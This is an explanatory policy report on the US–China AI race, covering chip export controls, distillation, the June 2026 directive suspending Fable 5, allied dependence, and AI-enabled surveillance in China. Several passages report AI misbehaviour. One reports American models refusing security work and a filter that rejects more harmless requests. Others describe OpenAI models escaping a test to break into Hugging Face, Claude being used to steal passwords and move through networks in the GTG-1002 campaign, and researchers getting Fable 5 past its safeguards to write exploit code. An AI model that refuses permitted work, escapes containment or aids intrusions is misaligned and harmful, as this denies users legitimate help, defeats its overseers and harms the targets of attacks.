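Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. A front company in a third country orders servers, assures the manufacturer that they will stay there, then repackages them and ships them to China. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors alleged that the group set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

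Chinese developers can rent compute abroad, as they do in Malaysia, without moving any hardware, because code, data and finished weights all travel over the internet. The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to control such rentals, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The BIS rule of November then introduced a licence requirement.

The rule also affects chips already installed. National Law Review explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it later uses its chips to serve a restricted customer. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. According to Katten, a supplier whose customer refuses to say who uses its data centre is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on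 social media. ByteDance runs such systems on a vast scale, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training a model.

Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed new models for lack of chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity. One would expect this if the restrictions were working, but the rule was less than two weeks old at the time, and Chinese developers may still find other suppliers.

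Finally, the US government allows some sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, and is well behind Nvidia's newest chips. In January BIS began to consider applications case by case and capped sales to China relative to US sales. China then held up imports, partly to protect its own chipmakers. Nvidia said in February that it had approval for small quantities but had earned nothing from them. Licensed sales had not ended the shortage by late November, when Tom's Hardware said Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips most.

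### How Chinese developers learn from American models

To distil a rival's stronger model, a developer opens many accounts, sends the model carefully chosen questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the rival's model also shows its reasoning, the developer's model can learn the intermediate steps.

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that distillation makes export controls on chips insufficient, because imitating a model takes much less compute than training the original. Its example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 for about $600. Alpaca is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because that figure excludes the large sum Meta had already spent training the model the researchers started with. They only adjusted Meta's model, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers need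 a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

The scale of distillation is in dispute. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, and China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Only Anthropic has the full records of its accounts, so outsiders cannot easily check its numbers or work out how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

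Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold compute advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The estimate then cuts that lead roughly in half, to 6.5 months, to account for distillation. This fits the observed gap, but the gap could have other explanations. Chinese engineers may have found more efficient methods, or China may have more chips than the estimate assumes.

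Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results in developing attacks. American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that would support the view that they depended on distillation.

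Chinese developers can download open-weight American models and build on them, but American companies keep their best models closed, so open release now gives away little of the lead over China. Chinese open-weight models help everyone else more, because once a developer such as Moonshot publishes a model, any government or criminal group with enough compute can use it without safeguards. AISI stresses that nobody can reverse the release. A six-month American lead over China is then also a lead of about six months over every other state.

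Theft of the weights would have a more sudden effect, because a spy or disloyal employee who copied them could give another state the model's full abilities at once. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI hardware and software for the benefit of Chinese companies. The case shows that insiders are a real risk, though it did not involve a model's weights. Even a successful theft of weights would remove the lead only for a time. The state that obtained them would need chips to run the model, and it would fall behind again when the American developer finished the next one, unless it could steal that one too.

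A state can also use its rival's product. The best-documented example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 and named GTG-1002. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the attackers built a control system around Claude's coding tool. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, stole passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its progress. The other tools were mostly unsophisticated open-source software, so Claude supplied much of the skill.

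China had no lag in AI models for this operation, because its hackers used an American model directly. This kind of access is less dependable than having a domestic model, though, because Anthropic could close the accounts.

### Do export controls hold China back?

Supporters of the controls point to complaints from Chinese developers. Anthropic cites executives at these companies who call the shortage of compute their main constraint, including one who described the effect of American chip supplies as "huge, really huge". The executives have little reason to exaggerate their weakness to customers and investors, though they may be trying to win more support from the Chinese government.

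Critics, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, have argued that the export controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei. If Nvidia can't sell to them, Huawei gets their money and their engineers' help in improving its software. DeepSeek is already adapting its programs to run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. On this view, the United States gains a few years and then faces a stronger rival that it can no longer restrict. The argument may be right even though Nvidia would profit from looser controls.

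China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before the main US export controls began in October 2022. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covered semiconductors. The controls may have made private companies much more willing to follow this policy, because before 2022 a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a slower domestic chip.

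Both sides could be right over different periods. The controls could reduce China's compute in 2027 and increase its chip production in 2035. Which effect matters more depends on whether the decisive years for AI come soon, as Amodei believes, or much later.

Several observations would help settle the dispute. If the controls mainly speed up China's self-sufficiency, Chinese factories should start making advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and Chinese developers should choose Huawei even when they can buy from Nvidia. If the controls mainly hold China back, its developers should fall further behind as the November rule takes effect, and recover if the United States loosens it. The coming year will be an imperfect test because American developers strengthened their defences against distillation only weeks before the rule came out, so either change could explain a wider gap.

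### Could the lead start to grow?

Anthropic believes that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress estimate suggests that a lead that long would be hard to achieve with compute alone, especially at the upper end. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds about 3.25 months. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage would give about 11 months, even with no distillation, and a lead of 24 months would take a roughly 170-fold advantage. These figures assume that every doubling adds the same amount of time, which may not hold.

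Anthropic's additional factor is automated research, in which the best models help to build their successors. This could lengthen the lead in time, and it could also widen the gap in capability that a lead of a given length produces. At AISI's February rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a model six months ahead can handle cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long as those its rival can handle. If automated research halved the doubling time for both countries, the same six-month lead would mean tasks almost six times as long. China would still reach each level six months after the United States, but its models would be much weaker than American ones at any given moment. An American cyber force would gain from this even if the lead never got longer.

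The lead itself would grow only if American developers passed through each stage faster than Chinese developers do when they reach it. More compute would help them. But Chinese developers that arrive later would know which approaches worked, and they may be able to distil a much better American model. Automated research could also run into limits that more AI workers don't remove, such as experiments that take weeks.

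The record so far fits a stable lead better than a compounding one. American developers have had far more compute for years, yet Chinese models still trail by roughly the average lag Epoch has found since 2023. This is weak evidence about the future, because models began doing a large part of AI research only recently. A lead that kept growing for a year or more after the leaks had narrowed would be a much stronger sign of compounding.

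If the lead stays at about six months, democracies will have little time to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that if they slow AI development by more than their lead allows, Chinese projects will overtake them. A single six-month pause would use up the whole lead unless China paused too. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer. The policies she examined imply that a larger lead is always better. Without a target, the United States could reach the 12-month lead that Anthropic wants and still conclude that it was too early to slow down.

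## What do allied countries without a frontier developer gain?

Most democracies have no frontier developer, so for them a democratic lead means an American one. They can benefit directly, by using American models, and indirectly, because better models help American forces and software companies protect them. In June 2026 the US government interrupted the direct benefit for almost three weeks without consulting its allies.

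### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. It also released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but much stronger safeguards, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AISI helped test those safeguards before the launch.

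Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the directive kept little from attackers, but Anthropic ran this test itself. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive for the directive, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report relies on a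 single source.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "'foreign person' wherever located". This covered a hospital in Germany, a Canadian on a temporary visa in Ohio and Anthropic's foreign staff.

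According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms lost access too. Anthropic's older models kept working.

| Date | Government decision | Who could use the models |
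|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence requirement for all foreign persons | No customers |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed partners | About 100 US organisations, Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of the controls | From 1 July, Fable 5 users worldwide |

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) attributes the figure of 100 organisations to press reports. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

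In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also rejects harmless programming requests more often. In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. None of the published terms guarantees that allies will keep access in a future dispute.

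### The legal basis and the motive

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two powers the government relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the government to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never before used either power to impose a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person.

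The directive also treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. The House had passed its bill on remote access in January because existing law did not clearly cover it. Rozenshtein considers the directive's legal basis plausible for the model's weights and perhaps for some dangerous outputs, but much weaker for all foreign use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked the department what evidence it had and whether it had skipped a legally required consultation.

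Many European politicians saw the episode as an attack on Europe. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that they misread the motive. According to the press reports he cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users. When that failed, they used export law, which applies to foreigners, because it was the only tool that worked immediately. He still criticises the result, because the order cut off a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal.

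Christakis's account of 12 June is persuasive, but it fits the later steps less well. When the government began to restore access to Mythos 5, American organisations got it back while foreign partners in the same programme waited. The government therefore gave its allies lower priority, even if it never meant to harm them.

The US government can also limit foreign access without issuing an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI complied.

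### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut opponents off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") and watch the traffic passing through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). One of the paper's examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that runs a messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

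Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, and identify the hub as a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. The US government closed a chokepoint in June. The same arrangement could also let it collect information that passes through the hub, which the theory calls the panopticon effect. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A foreign ministry that gives the model its documents therefore leaves copies with a company that must obey American court orders. No public account of the June episode suggests that the US government has used this access against an ally.

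A hospital can use the second-best AI model even if nobody else does, whereas a bank gains little from a payment network that few other banks have joined. In this respect, American AI models are a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT. An ally that loses access falls back from the best American model to the best one it can still run. If the US government cut off every American model today, the ally would have to use Chinese models about six months behind. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the same cutoff would set it back by one to two years. A longer American lead therefore gives allies better models while they have access, but also gives the United States more power over them.

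The United States can use this power selectively. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that gave 18 close allies preferential access to American chips and the most advanced model weights, and capped chip imports for most other countries, including Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main rules took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producer states to attach conditions to access. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American technology.

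Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that developers will get around any single point of control over AI. American limits on exporting encryption failed in the 1990s because programmers could publish and copy the software. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls may fail slowly, and that losing access for months while AI is improving quickly can do a country real harm.

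### The price of independence

A country could try to escape this dependence by training its own frontier model, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to doing so. They give these rough costs for training at the frontier and for more modest alternatives:

| Purchase | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |
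| Cluster of 100,000 advanced chips | $3–5 billion |
| Single training run for a large frontier model by 2027 | More than $1 billion |
| National hardware to run models for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Staff and facilities to test models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Less than $10 million |

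The prices for the data centre and the cluster come largely from a consultancy's estimates, but even large errors would leave a wide gap between the first three rows and the rest. A country also has to keep paying, because the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Reproducing an old model gets cheaper just as quickly. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can build last year's model while its adversaries develop the next one.

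The European Union has the largest programme among the allies. Through its InvestAI plan, it aims to raise €200 billion and pay for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have at most 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 already at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

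Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its main research supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British companies are using Isambard-AI to train a national open-weight model, which they plan to release in late 2026. The British government doesn't claim that these projects will match those of the leading American developers.

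Most national programmes also use American technology. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70 per cent of the projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Owning the hardware still helps, because the US government can stop the next shipment of chips but cannot remove chips from a data centre in Bristol as quickly as it cut off Fable 5.

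Mistral, a French company, is Europe's main AI developer. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026. The Center for a New American Security counted no European model among the 50 highest-ranked in April 2026, so Mistral's models cannot replace the best American ones. But France can use them without worrying that a foreign government will withdraw them, and in January 2026 its defence ministry announced a framework agreement with the company. For Germany or Italy, Mistral is still a foreign supplier, though one subject to EU law. Mistral also trains its models on Nvidia chips, so American export controls could limit its growth.

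### What dependent states can do

Because frontier training costs so much, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several cheaper layers of protection. The first is a negotiated guarantee of access, similar to agreements on energy or weapons supplies. The producer state would publish its criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if it cut them off. Allies have bargaining power because the United States relies on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

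Satellite navigation suggests why a guarantee may not be enough. European countries used the American GPS system for decades, but the United States could still deny them the signal in a crisis. The EU eventually paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its members' long alliance with Washington.

The second layer is to run models on domestic hardware. These are usually open-weight models, as a hedge against losing access to American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to practise switching to them and to store the weights locally, because a foreign state could also close a download site. The hardware need not be enormous. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, although serving a whole government would take many more. Small countries could share the cost through regional centres such as those of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme.

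Such a fallback would handle much of routine cyber defence, including sorting alerts and reviewing code, but would be less useful against an attacker with a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic mistakes such as unpatched software and default passwords, so a small state may gain more security by fixing those first.

### Protection without access

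Proponents of an American lead can reply that allies benefit even from models they do not control. When Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix hundreds of flaws, the browser became safer for its users in every country. OpenAI has since given NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity models. Christakis warns that Europeans who reject American models for the sake of independence would leave their banks and hospitals easier to attack.

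The military benefit could be larger. If better models make American forces more effective, those forces may deter an attack on Japan or Estonia even if neither country has the models. Taiwan has the most to gain, because a Chinese military lead would threaten it directly. China can also restrict its developers' future models, so allies would still depend on another country if China led.

This protection depends on the same government that controls the models. In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to enter peace talks. Ukraine, unlike Japan and the NATO members, has no defence treaty with the United States, but the pause showed how quickly military support can become a bargaining tool. Democracies outside the American alliance system, such as South Africa, have much less reason to count on American protection. The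 premise that an American lead serves democracies in general is therefore too broad, though close allies could still be much better off under it than under a Chinese one.

### The Chinese hedge

The most capable open-weight models are now largely Chinese, so a democracy that wants a backup in case the United States cuts off access may have to rely on a Chinese developer. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions push foreign governments and companies towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June directive. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* claims that European and Asian customers are already looking for other suppliers. However, the share price reflects investors' expectations, and neither source gives figures for how many customers switched.

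Chinese models can also be useful to defenders when American models refuse security work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones kept refusing.

A government that runs a Chinese model on its own computers can keep its data in the country, but the model may still reflect Chinese censorship or contain hidden behaviour that testers miss.

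The United States may also try to restrict this hedge. By July 2026, it was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and American start-ups and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral had protested. The start-ups proposed distinguishing between models operated by a Chinese company and published copies running on domestic hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing in Washington for restrictions at around the same time. If allies had to follow such restrictions, the US government would control both their main supply of models and their fallback.

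An American open-weight model close to the frontier would give allies a fallback that Washington could not withdraw. It would also give China the same model, which advocates of an American lead want to prevent.

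## Does AI built in an authoritarian state strengthen surveillance there and abroad?

A government that watches its own citizens needs AI that makes surveillance cheaper or more effective, and who built the AI may not matter. Most of the evidence on this concerns facial recognition from Chinese companies between roughly 2008 and 2021, and much less concerns language models.

### The cost of watching people

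In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. It also had 170,000 to 190,000 informers. Even so, it could follow only part of the population closely, because someone had to open each letter, listen to each recording and write up each informer's report.

People now produce far more text than any staff could read. Suppose each person in a city of 10 million sends 50 messages a day. A reader who spends five seconds on each message can read 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Reading all 500 million would take about 87,000 people, almost as many as the Stasi employed.

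Police have searched messages for forbidden words for decades, but people evade these searches with puns and code words. A language model can often work out what such a message means from the rest of the conversation. A city whose residents send 500 million messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each, produces 15 billion tokens daily. In 2025, OpenAI and Google charged about $0.10 per million input tokens for their cheapest models. At that price, processing every message would cost $1,500 a day, or about 5 cents per inhabitant per year.

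This estimate leaves out the cost of processing the model's instructions, generating its answers and collecting the messages. Even if those costs raised the total tenfold, to $15,000 a day, that amount would pay only a small fraction of 87,000 readers.

The police must obtain people's messages before they can use AI to read them. WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, does not use end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Tencent, can read what users write, and the authorities can ask Tencent for it. Where people use end-to-end encrypted apps, AI that reads messages is of little use unless the police can get into the phones.

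The calculation supports part of Amodei and Anthropic's argument that AI could free rulers from depending on human enforcers. It shows that a ruler no longer needs many people to read surveillance material, but still needs people to make arrests and guard prisons, unless machines can eventually replace them too.

### False accusations

Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million inhabitants are organising protests, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Because organisers are so rare, only about one flagged person in 100 is an organiser, even though the detector classifies 99 per cent of the population correctly.

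A police force that answers to independent courts could not arrest 101,000 people on such evidence. It would have to investigate each person, and innocent people could sue, go to the newspapers or vote against the government. An authoritarian state can question everyone on the list, close their accounts or stop them from travelling. Mistakes may even help the state, because people who see a neighbour punished for an ambiguous remark become more careful about what they say.

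False accusations still burden an authoritarian state. Detaining 100,000 people takes guards and cells, and it turns some loyal citizens into opponents. People also have less reason to obey if they expect to be punished either way.

The state can reduce the errors by checking messages in two stages. A cheap model reads every message, and a stronger one examines about two weeks of messages (20,000 tokens) from each person the first model flagged. In the table, the stronger model is assumed to cost 50 times as much per token.

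| Task | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one day's messages from 10 million people | 15 billion | $0.10 | $1,500 |
| Read one day's messages from 1.4 billion people | 2.1 trillion | $0.10 | $210,000 |
| Review the records of 101,000 flagged people | 2 billion | $5 | $10,000 |
| Review the records of all 10 million people | 200 billion | $5 | $1 million |

If the stronger model had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would leave about 980 organisers and 1,000 innocent people on the list. The two models are likely to misread some of the same jokes, so more innocent people would remain. Officers could also do the second check themselves. At half an hour per person, 300 officers would need about a month.

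These error rates are illustrative. Outsiders do not know how accurate any such police system is, and the police may not know either, since they cannot count the organisers they have missed.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps an authoritarian state control protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. The economists took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found about 28,000 by the police and other security bodies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

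The first test was whether unrest leads police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by more than 0.4.

Something else, such as rapid growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. On days with protests elsewhere in China, thunder or rain in a prefecture affects whether people protest there too, but it has no obvious connection with police budgets. The effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when they counted only the unrest that the weather predicts.

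The second test was whether the technology works. The economists looked at how much unrest occurred when the weather favoured protest, because police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Such weather led to more unrest everywhere, but the effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the places buying AI were simply better run.

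The evidence that AI suppresses protest is weaker than the evidence that protest leads to AI purchases. In the simplest version of the test, the data are compatible with a reduction in protest of anywhere from almost zero to about half. The prefectures that bought more AI may also have changed their policing in ways the data do not capture. The data on unrest come from news reports, and police who control protest better may also be better at keeping it out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes censorship a less likely explanation. They also caution that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability.

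Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the idea that AI reduces the need for people to watch others, but the police still needed staff to act on what the systems found.

### How police contracts help developers

Surveillance can also strengthen the companies that supply it. In the same study, a facial-recognition company that won its first police contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting.

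In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether access to police data helps facial-recognition companies develop commercial products. Training a facial-recognition system requires huge numbers of faces filmed from different angles, which police cameras collect. The economists compared police contracts in prefectures with many high-resolution cameras to those in prefectures with few. Both kinds of contract bring a company money and official connections, but contracts in prefectures with many cameras provide much more data. Companies with these data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than companies with data-poor ones. The two groups had not differed in this way before the contracts.

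A developer's home jurisdiction matters because a Chinese company could train on police footage that a foreign competitor could not get. The state gained better surveillance tools, and the company gained products it could sell elsewhere. However, the studies count new products and major updates, most of which are small improvements, so they do not show that surveillance contracts produce major inventions.

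The advantage may also be much smaller for frontier models. Developers train them mainly on text and code, much of it from the public internet, and street-camera footage adds little to a model's ability to reason or program. Police records could help a company build a specialised policing model, but no comparable study has tested whether they do.

### Xinjiang

The most extreme use of these systems has been in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records and flags people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app for officers and found that it directed them to investigate people for ordinary behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Many of the app's rules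 appeared to be simple conditions, for example that an officer should question anyone driving someone else's car.

According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or nearly two-thirds, to the camps they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The platform's criteria were so broad that it must have flagged many people who had done nothing wrong, but the authorities faced few consequences for false accusations and detained most of those on the list anyway.

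Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an example of repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". That is plausible for collecting and sorting data, but the region also advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in the year to mid-2017, so the technology came with a large increase in staff. The authorities also built the system years before today's language models existed. Xinjiang therefore shows how far a state can go with older technology and many officers, but it provides little evidence of what frontier AI would add.

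The technology alone does not explain why Xinjiang is so much worse than other places. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared the IJOP with systems in five other countries, including number-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. They found that features that enable repression, such as police reuse of administrative data and safeguards that existed mainly on paper, appeared in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They chose only six systems, partly because English-language information about them was available, so the comparison cannot show how common these features are.

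### Language models in censorship and policing

Language models could affect surveillance of speech more than they affect street surveillance, because they can interpret text. The fullest account of their use in China is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and its own tests of Chinese models.

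Researchers have found that AI now performs much of the online censorship in China. It scans large volumes of material, flags possible violations and deletes banned content within seconds. Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring their own platforms, which has created a market for tools that do this cheaply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies that could not build their own.

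More than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers showed that companies still need staff with political and cultural judgement that the software lacks. For instance, a reviewer may know that an innocent-looking number refers to a forbidden anniversary. Ryan and colleagues predict that better models will reduce this need.

Censorship is also built into the models. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or undesirable, a category that includes political content, and must test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a test with 200 politically sensitive images, Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese models censor pictures as well as text. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports research by Alex Colville of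 the China Media Project suggesting that this censorship is becoming stricter. A model that people consult every day can give them the Party's account before they read any other, whereas a censor can delete a post only after someone has written it.

Chinese police, courts and prisons are adopting AI. iFlyTek, a company best known for speech recognition, is a major supplier of their language-model systems. The government wants courts to use AI to draft routine documents and to recommend verdicts and sentences. Ryan and colleagues warn that these recommendations could make appeals harder, since a defence lawyer may not be able to find out why a system recommended a sentence.

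OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has closed for misuse, provide some evidence about individual users. In February 2025 OpenAI described a group that had used ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring social media. According to the group's documents, the tool looked for posts about anti-China protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently connected to a government body, who asked for help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing their travel bookings with police records.

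OpenAI could not confirm that the first group sent its reports to the authorities, and it had no evidence that anyone built the second system. The company is the only source for both cases and benefits from showing that it catches such users. Even so, the cases are some evidence of demand, because these users were working on surveillance systems that read text and combine records.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on facial recognition. It shows that Chinese officials and companies are buying, building and planning surveillance tools that use language models, but nobody has measured whether these tools lead to more arrests or fewer protests. A study like *AI-tocracy* would need years of data on where the police installed the tools, and most of the purchases are too recent to provide that.

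### Who buys surveillance technology from China

A Chinese developer can also strengthen surveillance in other countries by selling to their governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies sold to 83 countries and American companies to 57.

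The two countries had different customers. The economists used a standard rating of political institutions to divide importers into mature democracies and a group of autocracies and weak democracies.

| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States | From all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

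Autocracies tend to be poorer, so their purchases might differ for reasons other than politics. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with China's exports of other advanced goods and controlled for the size of each economy and its distance from China. China was still about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. It showed no such pattern for any other advanced technology, and the equivalent American gap was close to zero.

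American companies may be less willing to announce sales to dictators, which would make this contrast look larger than it is. The economists found similar results when they compared China only with exporters other than the United States. China's preference for autocratic customers was smaller but still present in deals made before 2018, when Microsoft became the first of three American companies in the data to restrict such sales.

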